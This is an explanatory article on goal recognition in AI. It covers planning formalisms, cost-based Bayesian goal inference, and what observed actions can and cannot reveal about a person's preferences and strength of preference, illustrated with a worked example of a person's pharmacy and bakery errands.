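# Goals and preferences: what plan recognition can recover from observed actions

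## Plans, goals and preferences: the terms and a worked example

Goal recognition is a branch of artificial intelligence that infers from a record of someone's actions which end state they are trying to reach. For example, a program might use the list of streets a woman has walked down to infer that she is going to the pharmacy. If that is right, the program has identified a goal that her actions serve, but it has not yet estimated how much she wants the medicine, what she would give up for it, or whether she would turn back if the trip took twice as long. Someone helping her needs that kind of information when two of her goals conflict.

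The question comes from research on plan recognition, decision theory, and work on machines that assist people. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* dates plan recognition research to the late 1970s. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, list smart homes, care for the elderly and software help systems among the applications.

### Planning problems

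Recognition builds on planning, the task of finding actions that lead from a given situation to a desired one. The basic form is the STRIPS problem, which takes its name from the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, write it as a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a set of facts that can be true or false. Planning researchers call them fluents.
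- I is the initial state, the set of facts that are true at the start.
- A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which consist of a list Add(a) of facts it makes true and a list Del(a) of facts it makes false. It also has a cost c(a) of zero or more.
- G is the goal, a set of facts that must be true at the end.

Taking action a in state s produces the new state (s ∪ Add(a)) \ Del(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing every fact in G, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. Classical planning also assumes that actions always have their stated effects and that the planner knows the initial state completely.

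A goal in this sense is a pass-or-fail condition on the final state. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) describes it as a partition of the possible states of the world into those that satisfy the goal and those that do not. Any ranking among plans that reach the goal must come from something else, which in the STRIPS model is the action costs.

### Ana's errands

Ana, an imaginary person, leaves home to run one errand at a pharmacy (P) and another at a bakery (B). Her trip ends at the last shop she visits. The pharmacy is 10 minutes from home, the bakery is 15 minutes from home, and the two shops are 12 minutes apart.

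Five facts are enough to write this as a planning problem: Ana is at home, she is at P, she is at B, the pharmacy errand is done, and the bakery errand is done. Only the first is true at the start. The action "go from home to P" requires that Ana is at home. After it, she is at P, the pharmacy errand is done, and she is no longer at home. The action has a cost of 10. The other legs work the same way. The model excludes time spent inside the shops. If the goal is to have both errands done, Ana goes to the pharmacy first in the optimal plan.

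| Trip | Errands done | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | none | 0 |
| Home to P | pharmacy | 10 |
| Home to B | bakery | 15 |
| Home to P to B | both | 22 |
| Home to B to P | both | 27 |

### Goal recognition and plan recognition

Ramírez and Geffner compare plan recognition to planning in reverse, since a planner looks for actions that achieve a given goal and a recogniser looks for the goal given some of the actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal recognition problem as a planning domain (roughly, the facts and actions without a goal), an initial state, a finite list of candidate goals, and an ordered sequence of observed actions. The output is a ranking of the candidate goals or a probability for each.

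The recogniser receives k of the full plan's m actions, in the right order but with possible omissions at any point. Someone who sees Ana go from home to the pharmacy may therefore have seen her whole trip or only half of it. Her candidate goals are the pharmacy errand, the bakery errand, and both together.

The definition usually comes with several assumptions. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) makes the common assumption that exactly one goal on the list is correct. In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) surveyed the field's stated and unstated assumptions and found some that apply by default when a paper does not mention them. By default, the observed agent (a person or machine) pursues a single goal and does not change it along the way. The agent is sensitive to cost but not necessarily optimal, and the observer shares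 its model of the world, including costs. The agent also behaves as if nobody were watching, a setting called keyhole recognition. Ana's case fits all these assumptions if "both errands" counts as one goal with two parts.

Plan recognition requires more than goal recognition. *Models of Intervention* quotes a 1978 definition by Schmidt and colleagues, in which the recogniser must both infer the goal and organise the observed actions into a plan structure. For Ana, "both errands" would answer the goal recognition problem, and "the pharmacy, then the bakery" would answer the plan recognition problem. Many papers use the two names interchangeably. Masters and Vered advise against this, because identifying the plan also identifies the goal, but identifying the goal does not always identify the plan. Ana, for example, could do her two errands in either order.

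What counts as a goal also depends on the level of description. Van-Horenbeke and Peer give the example of going to the bakery, which is an action for someone whose goal is to get bread, and a goal for someone deciding how to leave the house. Getting bread can itself be an action toward having lunch. In Ana's example the goals are errands, and the model does not include what she wants the bread for.

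Ramírez and Geffner derive the probability of each candidate goal from differences in plan cost. A probability of 0.9 for the pharmacy expresses confidence that the pharmacy is Ana's goal, though her wish to go there may be mild. The usual tests do not require a recogniser to estimate how strongly someone wants a goal, since they count an answer as correct when the true goal is among those the recogniser ranks highest. Gusmão and colleagues applied this criterion to four language models and to an older method that counts landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must contain. Across four benchmark domains with about 14 candidate goals per problem, the landmark method was correct in 45% of problems when it received a tenth of the actions and in 99% when it received all of them. The best language model, GPT-OSS-20B, went from 67% to 97%, but its early lead is partly due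 to returning more goals. With a tenth of the actions, it returned nearly five goals at a time, against 1.3 for the landmark method.

### Preference, utility and strength of preference

A goal concerns one condition, which either holds or does not, while a preference compares two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. In decision theory, X and Y are outcomes, the possible consequences of a choice. Wellman and Doyle require the set of outcomes to distinguish everything that the agent cares about and can affect. For Ana, an outcome would have to include both the errands she has done and the minutes she has spent.

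A preference order ranks all the outcomes. Formally, it is a relation, "at least as good as", with two main properties. It is complete, so any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, so a person who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice also ranks tea above juice. Completeness is the more doubtful as a description of people. The encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

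A utility function assigns numbers to ranked outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the numbers represent only the ranking, the utility is ordinal, and any numbers in the right order will do. Tea, coffee and juice can get 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 2 and 1. Ordinal utilities therefore cannot support any decision that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. One offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the other offers even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average utility, 3 compared with 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

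That distance is strength of preference, or how much better one outcome is than another. Decision theorists traditionally measure it with lotteries. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until the traveller has no preference between them. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. A utility function of this kind is called cardinal.

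A more familiar measure of the strength of a preference is what a person would give up for it. Suppose two commuters both prefer the train to the bus, but one would pay up to 50 cents extra for it and the other up to ten euros. They rank the options the same way and will both take the train when the fares are equal, but if the train costs a euro more than the bus, only the second will still take it. A trade-off is the rate at which a person would exchange one thing they care about for another, such as the extra minutes of commuting that a tenant would accept for every 50 euros off the rent.

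Definitions of "preference" differ. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences simply represent choices or dispositions to choose. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. On the judgement view, an observed action is evidence about a preference, and the same action can fit several different preferences.

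### Soft goals and soft constraints

Classical planning cannot express a condition that is wanted but not required. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added such conditions to PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. A soft goal is a condition on the final state that adds value if the plan meets it but is not needed for the plan to be valid. A soft constraint is a condition on how the plan unfolds, which the planner may break for a penalty. Someone cooking dinner on a hot evening must serve the meal, would like the kitchen to be clean at the end (a soft goal), and would rather not turn on the oven along the way (a soft constraint). In Gerevini and Long's own transport examples, all trucks should finish the day clean and back at their starting point, and no truck should visit any destination more than once.

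The formula that scores plans includes a numerical weight for each soft constraint or soft goal, which sets the penalty for breaking or missing it. These weights express trade-offs. Gerevini and Long consider a user who would rather have a plan that uses every airplane than one that saves 100 units of fuel. They suggest weighting the failure to use every plane 100 times as heavily as a unit of fuel, though at exactly 100 the two plans tie, so a definite preference needs a slightly larger weight. Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel describe a similar score for soft constraints, the sum of all action costs plus a penalty for each constraint the plan breaks.

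For soft goals, Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, give the compact version. Each soft goal p has a positive value u(p), and the worth of a plan π is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost:

u(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π), summing over the soft goals p that π achieves.

This quantity is the plan's net benefit. Doing nothing has zero cost, so if there are no hard goals, the best plan never scores below zero. The formula becomes important in oversubscription planning, where the budget is too small to achieve every goal.

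Ana's two errands can be soft goals in this sense. Let u_P be the number of minutes she would give up to get the pharmacy errand done, and u_B the number she would give up for the bakery errand. If u_P is 30, she would make a trip for the pharmacy alone if it took less than 30 minutes, and stay at home if it took more. We assume that doing both errands is worth u_P + u_B to her, which would be false if, say, the medicine were useless unless taken with bread. Measuring value in minutes lets us compare the errands with the time the trip takes, but it doesn't let us compare Ana with her neighbour, because a minute may be worth more to one of them than to the other.

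The observer knows the map and the travel times, and sees some or all of the legs of Ana's trip. Only Ana knows u_P and u_B.

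## What having a goal says about a person's preferences

An observer who correctly infers that Ana wants both errands done does not know u_P or u_B. But the inference rules out some preferences, and Wellman and Doyle worked out which ones. They treat a person's preference order over outcomes as basic, and a goal as a partial description of that order.

### Why two utility values are not enough

The simplest way to translate a goal into preferences is to allow only two outcomes, success and failure, and give success the higher utility. Wellman and Doyle reject this because an action taken for one goal usually affects other things the agent cares about. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, how good they are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes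 are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas, but an analyst who judged only by the goal would still count them as successes.

Treating success as better than failure in all circumstances also causes trouble when someone has several goals. Suppose that every outcome in which Ana has done the pharmacy errand were at least as good for her as every outcome in which she has not, and likewise for the bakery. The pharmacy goal would make a trip to the pharmacy alone at least as good as a trip to the bakery alone, and the bakery goal would make the reverse true, so Ana would have to be indifferent between the two trips. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved that the same indifference arises with any number of logically independent goals. Only three levels remain, for outcomes that meet all the goals, some of them, or none, so meeting nine goals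 out of ten is as good as meeting one. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give the example of someone who prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. On this reading, that person could not prefer a well-paid job with long hours to a badly paid one with short hours, or the reverse.

### Goals as preferences, other things being equal

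Wellman and Doyle's own definition compares only outcomes that differ in the goal and in nothing else. A condition is a goal if the person finds it at least as good as its absence ceteris paribus, that is, other things being equal. To say what the "other things" are, they describe each outcome by a list of attributes, which they call a framing. For a given condition γ, the framing splits an outcome into two parts: whether γ holds, and the residual, which is everything else in the description. Then γ is a goal in that framing if

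(γ, b) ≽ (¬γ, b) for every residual b that can occur both with γ and without it,

where ≽ means "at least as good as" and ¬γ means that γ does not hold. For a strict goal, the preference must also be strict for at least one residual. A person may therefore be indifferent to a goal in some circumstances, but no circumstances can reverse the preference.

The pharmacy errand is a goal for Ana if she would rather have it done than not, whatever the length of her trip and whether or not she also gets to the bakery. She might still rather stay at home than go to the pharmacy, since going takes her 10 minutes.

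Whether a condition counts as a goal can depend on the framing. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a person prefers to be out of the rain, prefers to wear a raincoat when in the rain and not to wear one otherwise, and prefers a dog without fleas. One framing describes each outcome by whether the person is wearing a raincoat, whether the person is in the rain, and whether the dog is free of fleas. In this framing, being out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because which the person prefers depends on whether they are in the rain.

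Suppose we replace the fact about rain with two others, "wearing a raincoat and out of the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and out of the rain". The new list still distinguishes every outcome. But for someone out of the rain, putting on the coat also changes both new facts, so no two of these outcomes differ only in the coat. That leaves only comparisons between outcomes in the rain, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal.

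Wellman and Doyle show that if a person cares about a condition in some circumstances, and neither it nor its opposite is a strict goal in every framing, then one framing will make the condition a strict goal and another will make its opposite one. A condition that is a goal in an exact framing, where every combination of attributes is a possible outcome, is a goal in every other framing too. They also suggest looking for a more fundamental goal than wearing a raincoat, such as being dry, or making the raincoat goal conditional on rain. A list of candidate goals needs the same care. If a designer has watched someone only on wet days and lists "wearing a raincoat" as a goal, a recogniser will keep confirming it, and an assistant might then bring the coat on a sunny day.

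### Which outcomes a set of goals ranks

With this definition, we can ask what follows from a whole set of goals Γ. Wellman and Doyle call an outcome ω goal-preferred to another outcome ω′ if both of these hold:

- ω and ω′ have the same residual.
- For each goal in Γ, either ω meets it or ω′ does not. In other words, ω meets every goal that ω′ meets.

They prove that these are the only rankings that follow from the goals: ω is goal-preferred to ω′ exactly when every preference order compatible with the goals ranks ω at least as high as ω′. If each outcome meets a goal that the other misses, some compatible orders rank ω higher and others rank ω′ higher.

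For Ana, there are four combinations of errands: none, pharmacy only, bakery only, and both. With time held equal, her two goals determine which she prefers in five of the six pairs, but not between pharmacy only and bakery only. The share of undecided pairs grows with the number of goals. Ten goals allow 1,024 combinations and determine a preference in only about 11% of the pairs, because in most pairs each combination includes something the other lacks.

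Ana's five possible trips all take different times, so no two have the same residual and we can't rank any of them from her goals. Wellman and Doyle suggest extending the definition to quantities such as cost, as long as more is always better or less is always better. If Ana always prefers a shorter trip, we can rank one of the ten pairs. She would rather do both errands with the pharmacy first than with the bakery first. Every other pair involves a trade-off between errands and time or between the two errands.

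Splitting a goal into parts is also unsafe. Suppose Ana must take her medicine with bread and has no bread at home. She might most prefer to visit both the pharmacy and the bakery, then to stay at home, then to visit only the pharmacy, and last to visit only the bakery. Making both visits is then a goal, but neither visit is a goal by itself. Planners routinely break compound goals into subgoals, and Doyle and colleagues use a preference order of this form to show that this can go wrong. A recogniser might correctly identify Ana's goal as making both visits, but if the bakery is closed, helping her get to the pharmacy could leave her worse off than staying at home.

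### Adding comparisons, fallbacks and numbers

Doyle and colleagues extend the definition so that a user can compare two conditions directly. "The pharmacy over the bakery" means that an outcome with only the pharmacy errand done is at least as good as an outcome with only the bakery errand done, if everything else is the same. This comparison ranks the two outcomes that Ana's goals left unranked. It does not determine whether she would still choose the pharmacy if it took an hour longer to reach.

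Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, ranks all possible states instead of dividing them into goal and non-goal states, and derives goals from the ranking. "Ideally B, given A" means that B is true in the best of the states where A is true. A user can then tell a robot to bring coffee, or to bring tea if there is no coffee. A company can prefer to deliver parts within 24 hours, make an exception for customers whose accounts are past due, and make an exception to that for important customers. Such statements give an assistant a fallback when the first choice is impossible. Boutilier chose a ranking without numbers partly because numbers are hard to get: a full calibration takes at least as many questions as there are possible states, and the number of states doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact. Without numbers, however, the ranking does not show how much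 worse tea is than coffee.

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, consider a planner that is uncertain about the effects of its actions and picks the plan most likely to achieve the goal. In general, this policy agrees with maximising average utility only if utility has one constant value when the goal holds at the end and a lower constant value when it does not. They also found 67 papers with planning algorithms in the proceedings of three conferences held between 1992 and 1996, and in 55 of them the only measure of a plan was whether it achieved the goal.

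Their model allows a plan to satisfy a goal partially. If the goal is to have a certain block on top of a red block, a user might assign 1 to full success, 0.7 to having it on top of something that is not red, and 0 to anything else. A further function describes how the value declines after a deadline. In the simplest version, the utility of an outcome c is a weighted sum:

U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + k_R U_R(c).

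Here U₁ to Uₙ measure how far the outcome satisfies each of the n goals, and U_R scores the resources used, such as time or fuel. The weights add up to 1, and the ratio of two weights shows how much satisfaction of one goal the agent would give up for more of another. The formula requires that the value of satisfying one goal does not depend on the others. Haddawy and Hanks therefore combine interacting conditions, such as a truck being loaded and being fuelled, into a single goal.

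A user with n goals must supply n + 1 weights, two functions for each goal, and at least one function for resources. Haddawy and Hanks find them by asking about lotteries, as in the example of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

Suppose Ana's U_R falls evenly from 1 for no time spent to 0 for an hour, and the weights are 0.3 for the pharmacy, 0.1 for the bakery and 0.6 for time. Each minute then lowers her score by 0.01, so the pharmacy errand is worth 30 minutes to her and the bakery errand 10. The pharmacy alone scores 0.80 and the two errands together score 0.78, so she should skip the bakery. If we swap the weights of the two errands, doing both still scores 0.78 but the pharmacy alone drops to 0.60, so she should do both. Her goals, in Wellman and Doyle's sense, are the same in both cases.

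The weights are therefore additional claims about the person. Wellman and Doyle criticise planners that assign each goal a fixed amount of utility, because this assumes far more about the user's preferences than people usually mean when they say someone has a goal.

### Desire and commitment

The definitions above treat a goal as something a person wants. Wellman and Doyle point out that in most planning systems, adopting a goal also expresses a commitment to pursue it. They analyse only the desire, so they call their account partial. The distinction matters for goal recognition because people do not act on everything they want.

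The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of this kind of commitment, in which a desire is only a potential influence on what someone does, while an intention controls it. A person who intends to do something at a certain time, and is able to, will do it or at least try. The person also treats the question of what to do as settled unless they find a reason to reopen it, which lets them make other plans around the intention. A person can reasonably want two incompatible things, but cannot reasonably intend both.

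By these criteria, a goal recogniser recovers an intention. Suppose Ana has errands at the pharmacy and the bakery and wants to do both, but has time for only one and walks to the pharmacy. Under the usual tests, "pharmacy" is correct and "bakery" is an error. Yet the bakery errand is still a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, since she would rather have it done, other things being equal, but her route gives no evidence of that preference.

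A recogniser can also correctly identify a goal that the person does not want in this sense. A man on his way to the dentist intends to sit in the dentist's chair, but he would rather not sit there if his teeth would be in the same condition either way.

A recovered goal often reflects a trade-off the person has already made. Ana may be walking to the pharmacy because she weighed her errands and preferred that one. But Bratman observes that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that attract them equally, so an intention need not reflect a preference. An intention can also outlast the reasons for it. If it starts to pour, Ana may keep walking because she has not reconsidered. People may also act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Whether that is possible depends on how intention relates to evaluation, and theories differ on this, according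 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention.

Sinhababu (2013) argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, rather than a separate state. If so, the recogniser does recover a desire, but only the one Ana is acting on.

Even when there was a trade-off, the observer learns only how Ana resolved that particular one. If she weighed the pharmacy errand against the 10-minute walk and went, the errand was worth at least 10 minutes of walking to her, but the observer can't tell whether she would have walked for 11 minutes or 300.

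### Whether there is a finer ranking to recover

So far we have assumed that Ana has values u_P and u_B that an observer could miss. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon gave reasons to doubt this. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices actually assign a value to every outcome and calculate which option is best. He proposed that they simplify. Someone selling a house might treat $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price and sort offers only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. This threshold is an aspiration level, and the seller takes the first offer that reaches it. Economists now call this procedure satisficing. It can save a lot of work. In two chess positions that Simon examined, a similar method cut roughly 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves to fewer than 100.

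If Ana chooses this way, a pass-or-fail goal may describe her accurately. The argument for this is strongest when a choice involves values of different kinds. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige without having any common unit for them. Simon's chooser sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all. In general, Simon argues, such a chooser does not have "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off". There might then be no particular number of minutes that Ana would give up for her medicine, and a recogniser that found her thresholds would have found everything there was to learn about her preferences.

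Simon's own house seller has finer preferences, however. To the objection that a rational seller would rather get $25,000 than $16,000, Simon replies that offers may come one at a time, and that two values may be a good enough approximation to a finer scale. Both replies are compatible with the seller preferring more money. In the paper's appendix, a seller who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. The rational threshold in the appendix also depends on this finer preference, together with the prospects of further search. It equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and continuing in the best way. If tomorrow is the last day and will bring either $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, the seller should accept anything above $15,000 today.

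More generally, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, note that satisficing becomes ordinary maximisation once utility includes the effort of computation. Wellman and Doyle similarly keep utility theory as the account of what people want, and bring in people's limits when describing how they decide. This approach works well for the house but less well for the jobs, because counting the effort of computation does not create a common unit for salary and climate.

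Laboratory studies have found satisficing in people who very probably had finer preferences. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) offered people sums of money written as strings of additions and subtractions, so that working out each option's value took effort. Most subjects checked the options in sequence and stopped when they found one that was good enough, although presumably they all preferred more money to less. What counted as good enough changed with the conditions of the choice. In an eye-tracking study of choices under time pressure, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found that people were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and that they decided when to stop looking by a rule that combined satisficing with optimal search.

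Final choices alone cannot distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser. A person who always examines options in the same order and takes the first good one makes the same choices as someone with a fixed ranking. If the order can vary and the observer does not know it, any choice is compatible with satisficing, because the chosen option may have come first. *A Satisficing Choice Model* therefore uses data on both search and choice. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two predictions for such data. A satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at all of them. The value of the best option found so far should also predict whether they keep searching.

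An observer can test whether someone has a finer ranking by presenting the options together, so that the person doesn't have to search for them. For example, an app could show Ana two routes that both get her home before lunch, one ten minutes shorter than the other. If she reliably picks the shorter route wherever it appears on the screen, she cares about more than being home before lunch. If she picks whichever route is at the top, the deadline may be all that matters to her. For the two jobs, the observer could raise one salary slightly. Someone who was exactly indifferent would now choose that job, while someone with no set rate for trading salary against climate might remain undecided.

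Another test is possible when no option meets every threshold. Simon expects aspiration levels to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find. If a job seeker repeatedly lowers their standard for climate before their standard for salary, that is evidence that they give salary priority, which could not be seen while jobs meeting both standards were available. The actions a goal recogniser observes ordinarily do not show which options Ana considered and rejected, or what she would have done if the pharmacy had been closed.

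## How goal recognition infers an end state from actions

Most early goal recognisers compared the observed actions with a library of plans written in advance. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner, which can work out plans for any goal as needed. They published a probabilistic version a year later, and many current recognisers build on the two papers.

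### Keeping the goals that fit an optimal plan

The 2009 method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with other actions in between. To check this, the planner computes the lowest cost of any plan for the goal and the lowest cost of a plan that also includes the observed actions in that order. If the two are equal, including the observed actions adds no cost, so the method keeps the goal.

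Planners take goals as input but not observations, so Ramírez and Geffner turn each observed action into an extra goal. For each action, they add a fact that becomes true only when the agent takes that action after all earlier observed actions, and they require every such fact to be true at the end.

Suppose an observer sees Ana walk from home to the pharmacy. The fastest trip for the pharmacy errand alone takes 10 minutes and includes this walk, so the observer keeps that errand as a possible goal. The fastest trip to both the pharmacy and the bakery takes 22 minutes and also includes this walk, so doing both errands remains a possible goal too. The bakery errand alone takes 15 minutes directly but 22 by way of the pharmacy, so the observer rules it out.

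In one of the paper's examples, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees three actions: the agent lifts T off A, lifts R off E, and later picks T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions, so "tray" is the inferred goal.

This method does not rank the goals that remain. It also removes any goal for which the agent has made even a slight detour. If the observer saw Ana add two minutes to her trip by walking around a park, the method would remove all three candidates.

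### From cost differences to probabilities

The 2010 method tolerates detours and gives each candidate a probability. Write O for the observed sequence of actions and ¬O for its absence. For each candidate goal G, the calculation has four steps:

1. The planner finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and contains the observed sequence.
2. A second call to the planner finds c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without containing the whole sequence.
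3. The cost difference is Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O). It is negative if avoiding the observed actions would have cost more.
4. The cost difference gives a likelihood, P(O | G), and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior: P(G | O) = α P(O | G) P(G), where α makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1.

The likelihood comes from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an option falls exponentially with its cost. Ramírez and Geffner make P(O | G) proportional to e^(−βc(G, O)) and P(¬O | G) proportional to e^(−βc(G, ¬O)). Since these two probabilities must add up to 1,

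P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G, O))).

The positive number β sets how strictly the agent is supposed to keep to cheap plans. Here is the calculation for Ana's walk to the pharmacy, with β = 0.1 and equal priors:

| Candidate goal | Cost with the leg | Cost without it | Cost difference | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy errand | 10 | 27 | −17 | 0.85 | 47% |
| Bakery errand | 22 | 15 | 7 | 0.33 | 18% |
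| Both errands | 22 | 27 | −5 | 0.62 | 35% |

These probabilities depend heavily on β. At β = 1, the pharmacy errand and the combination of both errands get about 50% each, and the bakery errand gets almost nothing. At β = 0.01, all three lie between 31% and 35%. Masters and Sardina (2019) saw the same pattern in their experiments in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* and chose β = 0.1. A probability of 47% therefore partly reflects the experimenter's choice of β.

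Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with a "noisy walk" on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for one of six cells, A to F. Horizontal and vertical steps have length 1, and diagonal steps have length √2. The agent ends at E, but its route fits no shortest path to any of the six cells, so the 2009 method would rule them all out. With the 2010 method, A, B and C are the most likely goals up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and only E after step 11.

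The paper gives some of the costs after step 6. Reaching A costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24, with the observed steps and 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07, without them, a difference of about 3.17. For C, the difference is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83. With equal priors and β = 1, these differences make C about seven and a half times as likely as A.

The likelihood uses only the best plan on each side and doesn't account for how many such plans there are. Masters and Sardina construct a grid in which one goal has two optimal paths and another has 3,003. If an agent is seen on a path that is optimal for both goals, the goals get the same score, although the observation is much less surprising under the goal with only two optimal paths.

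### The 2010 tests

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. Three were planning benchmarks, and the others involved a hacker attacking servers, a student moving around a campus, and someone preparing a meal. For each problem, they produced a plan for a hidden goal and gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions. The plans were optimal in four domains and suboptimal in the other two. Every action had a cost of 1, and every candidate goal had the same prior probability.

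They reported two measures. Q is the fraction of problems in which the hidden goal was among those ranked most likely, and S is the average number of goals that shared the top rank. With an optimal planner and 15 problems per setting, the results were:

| Domain | Candidate goals | Q, 10% of actions | S, 10% of actions | Q, all actions | S, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words | 20 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
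| Grid with keys | 7.5 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intrusion detection | 15 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistics | 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Campus | 2 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.47 |

Q can be below 1 even with an optimal planner. If every optimal plan for a rival goal contains the observed actions, but some optimal plans for the hidden goal do not, the rival gets the higher probability. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable, because the rival goal predicts the observations better.

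A block-words problem has 20 candidates and so requires 40 planning runs, which together took between 20 and 35 minutes. A greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but when given only a tenth of the actions, it never ranked the hidden word among the most likely.

The correct answer to each problem was the goal the experimenters had given the planner. They did not assign a value to reaching it, so these simulated agents had no strength of preference to recover.

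### Why the value of the goal cancels

Real people do have strengths of preference, and the formula removes them. Suppose that reaching G is worth R_G to the agent, in the same units as cost. A plan π that reaches G then has a net cost of c(π) − R_G. Both plans in the cost difference reach G, so we subtract R_G from both costs:

Δ(G, O) = [c(G, O) − R_G] − [c(G, ¬O) − R_G] = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

R_G no longer appears in the formula, so the likelihood is the same whatever its value. If Ana is on the pharmacy errand, the likelihood of her walk is 0.85 whether the medicine is worth 12 minutes to her or 300.

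This would also happen if the likelihood summed over all the plans for G instead of using only the one with the lowest c(π). Each plan's probability would be proportional to e^(−β(c(π) − R_G)), so every term would contain the same factor e^(βR_G), which cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1.

R_G cancels only if every plan in the comparison reaches G and R_G is the same for all of them. If the comparison included staying at home, R_G would matter, because a 10-minute walk is barely worthwhile for a gain of 12 minutes and obviously worthwhile for a gain of 300. If the medicine lost value with each minute of delay, a slow plan would lose more than a fast one, and the difference would remain in the formula. Someone would have to specify that loss in advance, for example by weighting each minute more heavily.

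The cancellation helps recognition because an observer rarely knows how much a stranger values a goal, and a wrong guess about that value cannot distort the likelihood.

The prior can still reflect how strongly Ana prefers each goal. Suppose she chooses her goal by a similar rule, with probability proportional to e^(β(R_G − c(G))), where R_G is what the goal is worth to her and c(G) is the least time she needs to reach it. If the pharmacy errand is worth 30 minutes to her and the bakery errand 10, the priors at β = 0.1 are 53% for the pharmacy, 4% for the bakery and 43% for both. After she walks to the pharmacy, the probabilities are 61%, 2% and 37%, compared with 47%, 18% and 35% under equal priors.

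But here the observer inferred her goal from her values, and we wanted to learn her values. Masters and Sardina mention a 2004 method by Mao and Gratch that also uses values to infer goals. If two goals are equally probable, it selects the one with the higher expected value. An observer who wanted to learn the prior itself would need a record of many trips.

Under this choice rule, candidate goals have equal priors only if R_G − c(G) is the same for all of them, so assuming equal priors also assumes something about the goals' values. The bakery is five minutes further from home than the pharmacy, so the bakery errand would have to be worth exactly five minutes more to Ana.

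The standard recogniser also takes action costs as inputs, and these represent the trade-offs a person makes along the way. If Ana would walk up to three extra minutes to avoid crossing a busy road, a modeller can add three minutes to the cost of every leg that crosses it. Without that addition, her detour looks like a mistake and may count as evidence against the goal she is pursuing. In the 2010 tests, every action cost 1, so the simulated agents had no reason to prefer one plan to another except its length. Other methods try to learn action costs from behaviour.

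### Ranking goals from the start and the present position

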